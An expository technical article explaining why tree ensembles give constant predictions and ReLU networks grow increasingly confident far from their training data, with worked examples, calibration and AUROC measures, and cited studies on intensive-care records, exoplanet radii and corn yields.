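# Predictions and uncertainty of tree ensembles and ReLU networks far from their training data

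## Forests, ReLU networks and the meaning of confidence

Decision forests and ReLU networks are among the most widely used machine-learning models. A decision forest combines many decision trees, and a ReLU network is a neural network built from rectified linear units. Both divide the input space into flat-sided regions and fit a simple function in each one. A forest fits a constant, while a network fits an affine function, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The regions cover the whole input space, although the training data fill only a limited part of it, so both models return a prediction, often with high confidence, even for inputs unlike anything in their training data.

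In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records from the first 48 hours of their stay. The inputs were 588 standardised statistics, such as the mean or maximum heart rate, blood pressure or blood glucose over different parts of the stay. The researchers then picked one statistic at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, repeating this a hundred times per model and factor. Values that extreme suggest a broken sensor or a unit error, so a trustworthy model's uncertainty should rise. Instead, most of the models tended to give more certain predictions for the corrupted records than for the genuine ones, and larger factors made this worse. Two network variants did not show this pattern, an "anchored" ensemble and a method called Bayes-by-Backprop, though Bayes-by-Backprop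 was also by far the worst at predicting deaths. Nor did two baselines that model the patient data instead of the outcome.

That experiment included no forests, but a similar one in astronomy did. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) describes a random forest that predicts a planet's radius from its mass, its temperature and several properties of its star. The heaviest star in the training data had 2.8 times the mass of the Sun. When the astronomers raised the stellar mass for one planet, GJ 357 b, and held the other inputs fixed, the predicted radius stayed the same for every value above 1.6 solar masses, so it did not change at 2.8, where the training data ended.

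### How trees, forests and networks produce an output

An algorithm grows a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the training examples. It starts with all of them in one group and tries questions of the form "is this feature below this threshold?". In a random forest, the candidate thresholds are midpoints between training values, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains. The algorithm keeps the split that makes the resulting groups most uniform, which for a numerical target usually means a small average squared distance from the group's mean. It then splits each group in the same way until a stopping rule applies. The final groups are the leaves. A leaf predicts the mean of its training target values or, in classification, the most common class among its examples, with the class shares as probabilities.

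Suppose a tree is trained on four examples with feature values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and targets 10, 12, 20 and 22. Without a split, the best constant prediction is 16, and the total squared error is 104. Splitting at 1.5 or 3.5 reduces the error to 56, and splitting at 2.5 reduces it to 4, so the algorithm splits at 2.5. The left leaf predicts 11 and the right leaf predicts 21. Inputs of 4 and 4,000 are both above 2.5, so the tree returns 21 for both.

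Single trees are unstable, so practitioners combine many. In a random forest, which Breiman described in *Random Forests*, each tree is trained on its own random resample of the training data and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The forest averages the trees' outputs or, for classification, takes a vote. Boosting builds trees one after another. It fits each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees, then adds the new tree's output, usually shrunk by some factor, to that sum. In the example above, the first tree leaves errors of −1, 1, −1 and 1, which the next tree is fitted to predict.

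A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not: max(0, t). A layer is a set of such units that all receive the same inputs, and a network stacks layers so that the outputs of one are the inputs of the next. The last layer omits the ReLU step. In a classifier it produces one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

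p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Logits of 102 and 101 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. Multiplying the original logits by ten, to 20 and 10, raises the leading class's probability to 0.99995.

For any given input, each unit in a ReLU network is either on, and passes its sum along, or off, and passes zero. A region is the set of inputs that share one on-off pattern. Within a region, the whole network is a single affine function, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend only on which units are on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) write this out layer by layer in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. In *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022)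 describe forests and networks with one formula, in which a tree has zero slope inside every region.

### Two senses of "unbounded"

Forests and ReLU networks both divide an infinite input space into a finite number of regions, so some regions must extend to infinity in at least one direction. These are the outer regions. The right-hand leaf of the small tree above is one, since its only boundary is at 2.5. Writers who call both models "unbounded" are correct about the regions but can mislead readers about the predictions.

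Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write a random forest's numerical prediction as a weighted average of the training responses, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so the prediction always lies within the range of those responses. A boosted prediction can fall outside that range, because corrections from different trees can add up at a combination of features that no training example had. It is still bounded, because it is a sum of finitely many fixed leaf values.

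A ReLU network's outputs are generally unbounded. Its logits keep following Vx + a however far the input moves from the training data, and *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) shows that if V has no zero entries, the logits go to plus or minus infinity as a single feature goes to infinity. In a network that predicts a quantity, the prediction itself grows without limit. In a classifier, softmax keeps the final probabilities between 0 and 1, but Hein and colleagues proved that under mild conditions the largest probability approaches 1 along almost every direction. A forest can be overconfident without any such growth. If every training patient in an outer leaf survived, the tree assigns survival a probability of 100% throughout that leaf, however far a new patient is from the training data.

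### What a stated probability should mean

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a region where that distribution has little or no probability. Standard practice assumes that all test inputs are in-distribution. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that this assumption often fails in practice. OOD inputs include more than those far from the training data. A photograph of a house number is OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles, yet its pixel values lie in the same range as those of any other photograph.

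Confidence is the largest class probability that a classifier gives for an input. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right in about 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Anyone with labelled test data can check this for familiar inputs, but an OOD input may have no correct label to check against. For example, an image of a house number has no correct label if the classes are objects such as frogs and trucks.

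Dey and colleagues argue that a calibrated model should return the class priors far from its training data. They reason that nothing there favours one class over another, so an input is equally probable under every class. Bayes' rule then gives each class its prior, the probability it had before anyone looked at the input. But the assumption of equal probability may be false. A very high reading on a blood test may be real evidence of danger even if no patient in the training data had one so high, and a model that returned the prior would ignore that evidence.

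### Reading the measures

Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common classes. Its confidence is 0.6 on five in-distribution inputs, three of which it classifies correctly, and 0.9 on five others, four of which it classifies correctly. Its confidence is 0.95 on three OOD inputs and 0.75 on a fourth.

| Measure | Working | Value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum confidence (MMC), in-distribution | (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.9) / 10 | 0.75 | Slightly above the accuracy of 0.70 |
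| MMC, OOD | (3 × 0.95 + 0.75) / 4 | 0.90 | Far above the prior of 0.5 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 is perfect |
| OOD calibration error (OCE) | (3 × 0.45 + 0.25) / 4 | 0.40 | 0 is perfect |
| AUROC, with confidence as the score | 5 of 40 pairs | 0.125 | 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance |

MMC is the average confidence over a set of inputs. To compute ECE, one sorts the inputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of inputs. The calculation here uses two bins, while Dey and colleagues use twenty. OCE, which they introduced, is the average gap between the confidence on an OOD input and the largest class prior.

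AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of all pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input in which the in-distribution input has the higher confidence. In the example, this happens only when an in-distribution input with confidence 0.9 is paired with the single OOD input at 0.75. The resulting AUROC of 0.125 means that the ranking is almost reversed, as it also was in the intensive-care experiment when scores fell below chance. Medical papers also use AUROC for the prediction task itself, where it is the chance that a patient who died received a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Most of the networks tested by Ulmer and colleagues did well on that task, with AUROCs of roughly 0.83 to 0.85.

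MMC and OCE are hard to interpret without knowing the priors. In one of the two patient databases used by Ulmer and colleagues, 13.23% of the stays ended in death, so the largest prior was 0.87. A network that predicted survival with 87% confidence for every corrupted record would have an OCE of about zero, but so would one that predicted death with 87% confidence, because the formula compares only the largest probabilities and ignores which class they belong to.

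Models that predict quantities can instead give an interval for each input. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. If the intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time and they contain 18 of 20 true values, coverage is 90%, as intended. If they contain 11 of 20, coverage is 55% and the intervals are much too narrow. *Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021) reports significant under-coverage at the largest and smallest values of the signal it estimates, which are also near the edges of the data, so intervals can evidently be too narrow even within the range of the data.

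### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Accuracy measures how often the model's predictions are right. ECE, OCE and coverage assess whether its stated uncertainty is right. AUROC measures how well a user can tell from the model's output that an input is unfamiliar. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Ulmer and colleagues trained models on patients from one database and tested them on patients from another, then swapped the two. The two sets of records hardly overlapped when plotted together, but the models still predicted deaths well. No network's uncertainty scores reliably distinguished the databases in both directions, so they gave no dependable warning that the patients were unfamiliar. This did little harm for these patients, but a user could not have known that beforehand.

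A model can also flag unfamiliar inputs well and still be badly calibrated on them. Dey and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One classifier used ACET, a training scheme by Hein and colleagues that lowers confidence on noise images, and another used Dey and colleagues' own density-based method. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.98 for ACET and 0.97 for the density method, but the OCEs were 0.90 and 0.01. With ten equally common classes the prior is 0.1, so an OCE of 0.90 means that the ACET model, when shown house numbers, was on average almost 100% confident in one of the CIFAR-10 classes. Its AUROC could still be high because AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, and even a tiny difference in confidence ranks them well if it consistently separates familiar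 from unfamiliar inputs.

Dey and colleagues conclude that calibration is harder than flagging inputs far from the training data, and that a well-calibrated model can also flag such inputs. That seems too strong if confidence is the only score. Suppose two classes overlap, so that some ordinary inputs are equally likely to belong to either. A calibrated model returns 50% for them. It also returns 50% for an input far from the data, because that is the prior, so confidence alone can't distinguish the two cases.

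A single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the process that produces the data, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Ulmer and Cinà cite later work showing that the output of one network is not enough to separate the two, though several networks can, in principle, do so. If two networks both return a 50% probability of survival, both outputs indicate that the outcome is uncertain. If one returns 99% for survival and the other 99% for death, their average is again 50%, but the disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the answer.

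## What a forest predicts beyond its data

As an input moves away from the training data, the prediction of each tree in a forest eventually stops changing. The disagreement between the trees then stops changing too, so it gives no warning that the input is unfamiliar.

### Why the prediction stops changing

An input that starts at a and moves in a fixed direction d is at x(t) = a + t·d after t steps. Each split in a tree compares one feature j with one threshold s. Along this path the feature equals a_j + t·d_j. If d_j is zero, the feature doesn't change, so the comparison always gives the same result. Otherwise the feature steadily increases or decreases and crosses the threshold at most once, at t = (s − a_j)/d_j.

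A tree grown on n examples has at most n leaves, and therefore at most n − 1 splits. An input moving away from the data in a straight line crosses each split's threshold at most once, so after the last crossing it stays in one leaf. A forest has finitely many trees, so the input eventually stays in one leaf of every tree. Anything that depends only on which leaves the input falls in is then constant, including the class shares, the mean, any band of quantiles and the spread between trees.

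The leaves an input ends in depend on the direction in which it moves away from the data and on the values of any features that stay fixed. A forest therefore has many predictions far from its training data, one for each combination of final leaves. For example, two patients with the same impossible heart rate can get different predictions if their other readings differ.

When only one feature changes, the input crosses its last split threshold before leaving the range of the training data, because each threshold is halfway between two training values. *Decision Trees*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, describes trees as piecewise constant and "not good at extrapolation".

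This problem is common in forecasting, because forecasts are for dates after the training data. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses boosted trees to model when hard drives fail, and notes that a calendar-year feature stays at the leaf that holds the last training years. The trees therefore treat every future year like those years as far as that feature is concerned.

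The ray argument does not cover categories absent from training, because they have no position on a numerical axis. The drive study treats an unknown drive model as a missing value. If a feature had no missing values in training, scikit-learn sends a missing value down the branch with more training examples, so the input again gets an ordinary prediction.

### Three trees and a straight line

Suppose a forest of three trees is trained on x = 1, 2, …, 10 with y = 2x, and the trees' last leaves differ because of resampling and stopping rules.

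| Examples in the last leaf | Leaf begins above | Responses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 8.5 | 18, 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 7.5 | 16, 18, 20 | 18 |

Every x above 9.5 falls in the last leaf of all three trees. The forest predicts 19 there, and the standard deviation between the trees is √(2/3), or 0.82. The prediction is already too low at x = 10, which is a training point. At x = 11 the true value is 22, so the forest is off by 3. At x = 1,000,000 the true value is 2,000,000, but the forest still predicts 19 with the same standard deviation.

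A more careful variance formula gives a larger uncertainty, but it is still constant beyond the data. *Hyperboost* (2021) describes the formula used in SMAC, a tool that tunes the settings of other algorithms. Each leaf stores the mean and variance of its training responses, and the forest's variance is the average of the leaf variances plus the variance of the leaf means. In the example, the leaf variances are 1, 0 and 8/3, which average 1.22. Adding the variance of the leaf means, 0.67, gives 1.89, or a standard deviation of about 1.4. (SMAC also rounds very small leaf variances up to 0.01, which makes almost no difference here.)

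Quantiles behave the same way. If each tree gets a third of the weight, divided equally among the examples in its last leaf, the responses 16, 18 and 20 get weights of 2/18, 5/18 and 11/18. The band from the 5th to the 95th percentile then runs from 16 to 20. The true response is above 20 for every x above 10, so this nominal 90% band has zero coverage there.

### Where the missing uncertainty causes trouble

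Bayesian optimisation depends heavily on uncertainty estimates. It looks for good settings of a process that takes a lot of time or money to run. It fits a fast model to the trials so far, then chooses the next trial where the model predicts a good result or a very uncertain one. If uncertainty doesn't rise in unexplored areas, the search is unlikely to go there. *BeBOP* (2023), which tunes robot movements such as pushing a peg into a hole, criticises the variance across trees for this reason. *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) likewise found that the variance of a standard random forest "remains constant in unexplored areas".

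The second paper attributes the problem to how a standard forest picks the best split at each step. This explains the forest's behaviour in gaps inside the data well. If there are no examples between 4 and 8, trees that split there tend to choose the midpoint, 6, so they agree almost everywhere in the gap. As *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* points out, combining many trees then still gives a step-like prediction. Random thresholds would make the trees disagree inside the gap, but they can't make the disagreement grow beyond the last training value, because each tree still has only finitely many thresholds. The design of *BeBOP* fits this reading, since it uses more heavily randomised trees and also adds a separate linear term to the standard deviation.

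The predictions of Gaussian processes, the usual alternative in this field, depend on distance from the training points. *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2015) cites an earlier comparison on a simple regression problem. Away from the training data, the Gaussian process returned smoothly to its prior and became more uncertain, while the forest did not. Mondrian forests, which allow a distant input to branch off before it reaches a leaf, are designed to combine the speed of trees with the Gaussian process's behaviour away from the data.

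### The range of a forest and of a boosted sum

A random forest's prediction is a weighted average of training responses (with weights of 2/18, 5/18 and 11/18 in the example above), so it can't be above the largest response or below the smallest, however far the input is from the training data.

In practice a forest rarely reaches even those limits. Ten draws with replacement from ten examples miss any given example with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Roughly a third of the trees would therefore lack the example with the highest response, and if no other example has the same response, those trees must predict lower values.

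In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained forests on 735 concrete mixes with a compressive strength above 25 megapascals and tested them on the 295 mixes at or below 25. A forest can't predict a strength below that of its weakest training mix, so it overestimates all 295. The test is artificial, since nobody would normally choose training data by the value they want to predict.

A simulation in the same paper illustrates that the limited range and the constant prediction are separate problems. The response was a function of ten features plus 10Z plus noise, with Z between 0 and 0.8 in the 1,500 training examples and between 0 and 1 in the 300 validation examples. Errors were relatively large where Z exceeded 0.8, even though many of those responses were well inside the training range because the other features varied a lot. These errors arose because the forest treated Z = 1 like a value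 below 0.8, which alone lowers the prediction by at least 2 units.

A boosted sum can leave the range of the responses, but it too becomes constant far away in any direction, because each of its trees has a last threshold to cross. Consider three examples with two features: (0, 0) with response 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) with response 10 each. The first tree splits once, on the first feature, and predicts 5 on the left and 10 on the right, leaving errors of −5, 0 and 5. The second tree splits on the second feature and predicts −2.5 below the threshold and 5 above it. At (1, 1), which is not in the data, the sum is 10 + 5 = 15, or 1.5 times the largest response. Further trees of the same kind bring this prediction closer to 20. Both thresholds are at 0.5, so the first two trees alone also predict 15 at (1,000, 1,000).

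Whether a prediction of 15 or 20 is better than a forest's maximum of 10 depends on whether the two effects are additive, which boosting can't determine either.

Some boosted models also have limits that follow from how they compute errors. *Generalised Boosted Forests* adds two random forests to an initial constant and, for yes-or-no outcomes, works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If both outcomes are equally common, the constant is 0 and the first forest can add or subtract at most 2, so the probability after the first forest stays between 0.12 and 0.88. The second forest widens this range but does not remove the limit. In the paper's simulations, the 95% confidence intervals had 0% coverage for some extreme true values. The paper attributes this to true values outside the range the model can reach and to variance estimates too small for the intervals to include them.

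A bounded prediction can be an advantage. On the scikit-learn mailing list, Olivier (2018), in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, pointed out that a tree, unlike a linear model, avoids absurd predictions such as negative ages, fractions above 100% or six stars out of five. But when *Progression* (2024) compared a random forest with three methods designed to extrapolate, using test inputs shifted well beyond the training range, the forest did worst in every scenario. The test functions kept changing outside the data, so a constant prediction could not follow them. For a quantity that levels off, a constant may be the best guess available, but its uncertainty should still grow with distance from the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) aims to achieve this by putting a Gaussian process in each leaf.

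### How confident a forest is far away

In classification, the final leaves determine the predicted probability far from the data. In a small example from the scikit-learn documentation, a tree is trained on one example of class 0 at (0, 0) and one of class 1 at (1, 1). At (2, 2) it gives class 1 a probability of 1, based on a single training example, and by the ray argument it gives the same probability at (2,000,000, 2,000,000).

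If a final leaf instead holds twelve patients who survived and eight who died, the tree gives survival a probability of 0.6, however far the input is from the training data. If the two classes are equally common, this is only 0.1 above the prior, whereas a pure leaf gives its class a probability 0.5 above the prior.

Trees in a forest are often grown until each leaf contains training points from only one class, so each tree predicts a probability of 0 or 1. The forest's confidence then depends on how many trees agree. If a point moves away from the data starting in the middle of one class's region, nearly all the trees will usually keep predicting that class, and confidence stays close to 1. If it moves away along the border between two classes, some trees predict one class and some the other, so confidence can stay near 0.5 indefinitely.

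Dey and colleagues write that forests "can also exhibit overconfidence" outside the data, but this is not guaranteed. In a ReLU network, the slope learned at the edge of the data drives confidence towards 1 in almost every direction. A tree's function is flat within each region, so a forest's confidence at the edge persists farther out but need not rise.

Boosted tree classifiers usually add up leaf values and convert the sum into a probability, so a log-odds sum of 5 becomes a probability of 0.993. Far from the training data, the sum is finite and stops changing, so the probability stays below 1, though it may be so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

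### Corn yields in Iowa

The corn forecasts by Zhang and colleagues are a more realistic test than the concrete mixes, because the shift came from time and weather. Their data covered Iowa's 99 counties from 1988 to 2015, with 2,689 observations and 49 predictors, including a soil rating and monthly averages of temperature, precipitation and a drought index. To forecast a year, the researchers trained on all earlier years and supplied the new year's weather up to September. For 2015, the forest's root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was just over 10% higher than ordinary linear regression's.

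Their two explanations are that some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data, and that yields have risen over time with better seed and farming methods. A random forest can't forecast a yield above the highest it was trained on, even when the trend points to a record crop.

Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't distinguish between them. It is also unclear how linear regression followed the trend in technology, since the paper describes the predictors as weather and soil measures. If the calendar year was not among them, the regression could have picked up the trend only indirectly. A straight line is also unreliable for extreme weather because, as the researchers note, very high and very low temperatures can both reduce yields. The result is good evidence that a forest can predict less accurately than a much simpler model on a real forecasting task,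 but weaker evidence about why.

### Radii of exoplanets

The planet-radius forest in *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* predicted well on data like its training data. The astronomers trained it on three quarters of 506 objects with known mass and radius, nearly all exoplanets, using seven features. On the other 127, its root mean square error was 1.8 Earth radii, compared with 2.5 for Forecaster, an earlier model that predicts radius from mass.

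The astronomers then applied the forest to 488 planets with no measured radius. Four of these were heavier than any planet in the training data, so they tested what the model does outside its range. When they raised the mass of GJ 357 b's star, the predicted radius of the planet stayed constant above 1.6 solar masses. When they lowered the temperature of TOI-163 b's star, the predicted radius stopped changing at 4,500 K, even though the training data included stars as cool as 2,560 K. A user who checked only whether an input lay between the training minimum and maximum would have missed that the prediction was already constant there.

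In such cases, the forest returns the average of the final leaves, which depends on the planet's other features and is usually less extreme than the upper or lower bound of the training radii. The paper describes the forest as returning one of these bounds, which is not quite accurate. Averaging also affects unusual planets that are not far-field inputs. For example, the forest predicted a radius of 15.7 Earth radii for WASP-17 b, one of the largest known planets, whose radius is 22.3. The astronomers note that the training sample contained few planets like it.

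Their method for error bars has a further weakness outside the training data. They drew new values for each feature from within its measurement uncertainty and ran the same forest on them. If all the values drawn for a star's mass lie beyond the last threshold, they lead to the same leaves and the same predicted radius. Uncertainty about the mass then adds nothing to the error bar, even if the star is far heavier than any in the training data.

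## What a ReLU network predicts beyond its data

Far from its training data, a forest's prediction stops changing. A ReLU network's output eventually becomes a linear function of distance in each direction, usually with a nonzero slope. This is why its predictions can grow without limit and its confidence rises, as described earlier.

### How on-off patterns divide the input space

A first-layer unit with weights w and constant b switches between on and off where w·x + b = 0. This border is flat (a line for two inputs, a plane for three), so it divides the input space into two half-spaces.

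Now fix the on-off state of every first-layer unit. Every output of the first layer is then an affine function of x. A second-layer unit takes a weighted sum of these outputs, which is again affine, so its own on-off border is also flat within this part of the input space. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and colleagues express the pattern as a diagonal matrix Σ, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off:

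f(x) = W₂Σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Vx + a, with V = W₂ΣW₁ and a = W₂Σb₁ + b₂

More layers make the products longer, but the result still has the form Vx + a.

Each region is therefore the overlap of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. This makes it convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The number of regions is also finite, because N units have at most 2^N on-off patterns, most of which usually never occur. For one hidden layer, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) traces the exact maximum to a 1975 result by Zaslavsky on how hyperplanes divide a space. By that formula, 100 units with two inputs make at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2^100, which is about 10^30. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that research on the maximum for deeper networks has lasted more than a decade, but the argument below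 only needs the number to be finite.

A simple example network has one input, two hidden units and two classes. Its first logit is z(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5·max(0, x − 1), and its second logit is always 0.

| Inputs | Units that are on | First logit | Slopes of the two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | None | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | The first | x | 1 and 0 |
| x > 1 | Both | 0.5x + 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |

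Two units have four possible patterns, but the second unit is never on without the first, because no x is both above 1 and below 0. The slopes in the last column are the rows of V. With two classes, a first logit of z and a second logit of 0, the first class has probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At x = 1, the first logit is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The logit and probability rise to 5 and 0.993 at x = 9, and to 10 and 0.99995 at x = 19.

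### Why confidence approaches 1

Hein and colleagues multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. They first show that αx eventually stays in one region. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so αx cannot leave a region and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, αx must eventually reach the last one it will enter. The proof works for a straight line from any starting point. Ulmer and Cinà adapt it to the case where only one feature grows.

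In the last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. Let k be the class with the largest value of v_k·x. Its lead over any other class l is

f_k − f_l = α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second is fixed, so the lead grows without limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_k) gives

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(f_k − f_l))), where the sum runs over all other classes l

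Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so p_k approaches 1.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest value of v_k·x. If their rows differ, they tie only when x lies on one hyperplane through the origin, which has no volume. A network has finitely many regions and classes, so all these hyperplanes together have no volume either, and the theorem holds for "almost" every x. For example, if an input moves exactly parallel to the border between the two leading classes, the gap between their scores stays constant, and if it moves nearly parallel, the network's confidence grows slowly. If the two rows are identical, however, the classes tie in the whole region, so the theorem requires that V have no two identical rows in any region.

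Confidence approaches 100% quickly. In the example, the first logit rises by 0.5 per unit of x beyond x = 1, so the other class's probability eventually falls about tenfold for every 4.6-unit increase in x. Confidence reaches 99% at x = 8.2, 99.9% at x = 12.8 and 99.99% at x = 17.4.

The proof doesn't use the training data or the true classes. In the last region, the network eventually predicts the class whose logit rises fastest, whether or not any evidence supports that class there. The prediction may be correct, as when a very high blood-test reading does indicate danger. But the network's confidence would rise just as much if the risk levelled off or reversed beyond the highest reading in the training data.

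Ulmer and Cinà prove that confidence approaches 1 as a single feature grows, provided that V has no zero entries in the last region and no repeated entries in that feature's column. Each entry in the column is the rate at which one logit changes with the feature, so if two classes have equal entries, the gap between their logits stays constant. The intensive-care experiment is close to this case because the researchers multiplied one statistic at a time. In an artificial example with two features, Ulmer and Cinà found a zero entry in V at only about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in one outer region.

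### When confidence stays low

For negative inputs, the example network violates Hein and colleagues' condition. Both units are off, so both rows of V are zero and both logits are 0. Confidence is therefore 0.5 at both x = −1 and x = −1,000,000.

If the two classes are equally common, 0.5 matches the prior, but only by coincidence. When every unit in the last hidden layer is off, the logits equal the output layer's biases, which are both 0 here. If the first bias were 2, the network would be 88% confident in the first class for every negative x. In either case its prediction is constant there, like a forest's, and may or may not be confident.

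Hein and colleagues consider their condition that no two rows be identical very weak, because they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because the conclusion still holds if the identical rows belong to classes whose scores fall further and further below the highest score.

Specially trained networks can be an exception. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) measured the confidence of several networks trained on CIFAR-10 while moving in random directions away from images in a related dataset. Average confidence rose to the maximum for all but two of the models, even those that had low confidence on the original images. The two exceptions were the researchers' own modified design and GOOD,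 an earlier method that trains a network to keep its confidence low on unrelated images and everything close to them. In every distant region that Meinke and colleagues examined, all units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off, as in the example for negative x. They warn that this doesn't guarantee low confidence in other directions.

Leaky ReLU, a common variant, removes this exception. It multiplies negative sums by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. In the example, the first logit becomes 0.005x + 0.005 for negative x. At x = −1,001 it is −5, so the network is 99.3% confident in the second class. The logit changes a hundred times more slowly than on the positive side, but confidence still approaches 100%.

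### Why temperature and rejection do not help

Practitioners often correct overconfident classifiers by dividing all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They usually choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary data. With T = 10, the example network's confidence at x = 19 falls from 0.99995 to 0.73. But the network still becomes overconfident at larger x, with confidence 0.993 at x = 99 and 0.99995 at x = 199. Setting T = 10 also lowers the confidence at x = 1 from 0.73 to 0.52. With two classes, dividing by T doesn't change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays the same.

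Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, has a similar limitation. It tends to make the slopes in V smaller, but the theorem applies to slopes of any size, as long as they differ. Hein and colleagues used weight decay in all their networks, including the ordinary ones they tested for overconfidence.

A reject option lets a classifier refuse to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose the example network's training data lay between −1 and 2. Its confidence is 0.82 at x = 2 and higher at every larger x. Any threshold that accepts x = 2 therefore also accepts x = 19 and x = 1,000,000. Raising the threshold makes the network reject familiar inputs such as x = 2 before it rejects these distant ones.

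One could instead reject inputs on which the network is unusually confident. In the example, a ceiling of 0.82 would work on the positive side. Real classifiers leave little room for a ceiling below 1, because they are already very confident on familiar inputs. Hein and colleagues' ordinary networks averaged 0.991 confidence on test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.949 on those from CIFAR-10.

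Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on a classifier's output can identify these inputs as out-of-distribution. Their argument is convincing for methods that use only the largest probability, but the conclusion is too strong if the output includes the raw logits. The first logit in the example is 1.5 at x = 2 and 10 at x = 19, so a limit on the size of the logits would flag x = 19. It would not flag x = −1,000, where the logits are the same as at x = −1.

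### How far trained networks have to go

The theorem doesn't specify how far an input must move before confidence becomes high. Hein and colleagues measured this on four ordinarily trained image classifiers. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and a ResNet, a deeper network in which some connections skip layers, for the other datasets. For each network, they generated 10,000 images of random noise with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then looked for the smallest factor, no less than 1, by which they could multiply each image to bring the network's confidence to 99.9%.

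A second test limited the multiplied pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and measured how often confidence was above 95%.

| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after the values were forced back |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Multiplying a noise input by a large enough factor always raised the network's confidence to 99.9%, as the theorem predicts. This also held for networks trained to be unsure about noise, though most of them needed larger factors.

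An image multiplied by 8.1 is not a valid image, since most of its pixel values are above 1. The theorem doesn't apply to valid images, because their pixel values cannot grow without limit. The second test is therefore separate evidence that the ordinary networks can be overconfident on images a camera could in principle produce. But these images are unusual even for noise, because about 88% of the values are above 1 after the multiplication and are then set to 1, which leaves a nearly white picture with scattered darker or coloured specks.

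The 10,000 trials in the scaling test also cover a limited range of directions from the origin. All the noise values are positive, so the directions of any two images are typically about 41 degrees apart, whereas unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are about 90 degrees apart. Meinke and colleagues' experiment covers some of the missing directions, because their noise had both positive and negative values and they started from real images.

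These networks date from 2019 or earlier, and the factors could be very different for a network with another design or training method. The theorem doesn't depend on these factors and holds for a ReLU network of any size, however accurate it is on ordinary data.

### Straight lines in regression

A network that predicts a quantity usually has a single output and no softmax. Once an input moving in a straight line reaches its last region, each further step of equal size changes the prediction by the same amount. The earlier forest trained on y = 2x for x from 1 to 10 predicted 19 at x = 1,000,000, where the true value is 2,000,000. A network that fits the last training point and continues with a slope of exactly 2 would be correct there. With a slope of 1.9 it would be about 100,000 too low, while the forest is almost 2,000,000 too low. But if the true value levelled off at 20 beyond x = 10,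 the forest would be off by 1 and the network with slope 2 by almost 2,000,000.

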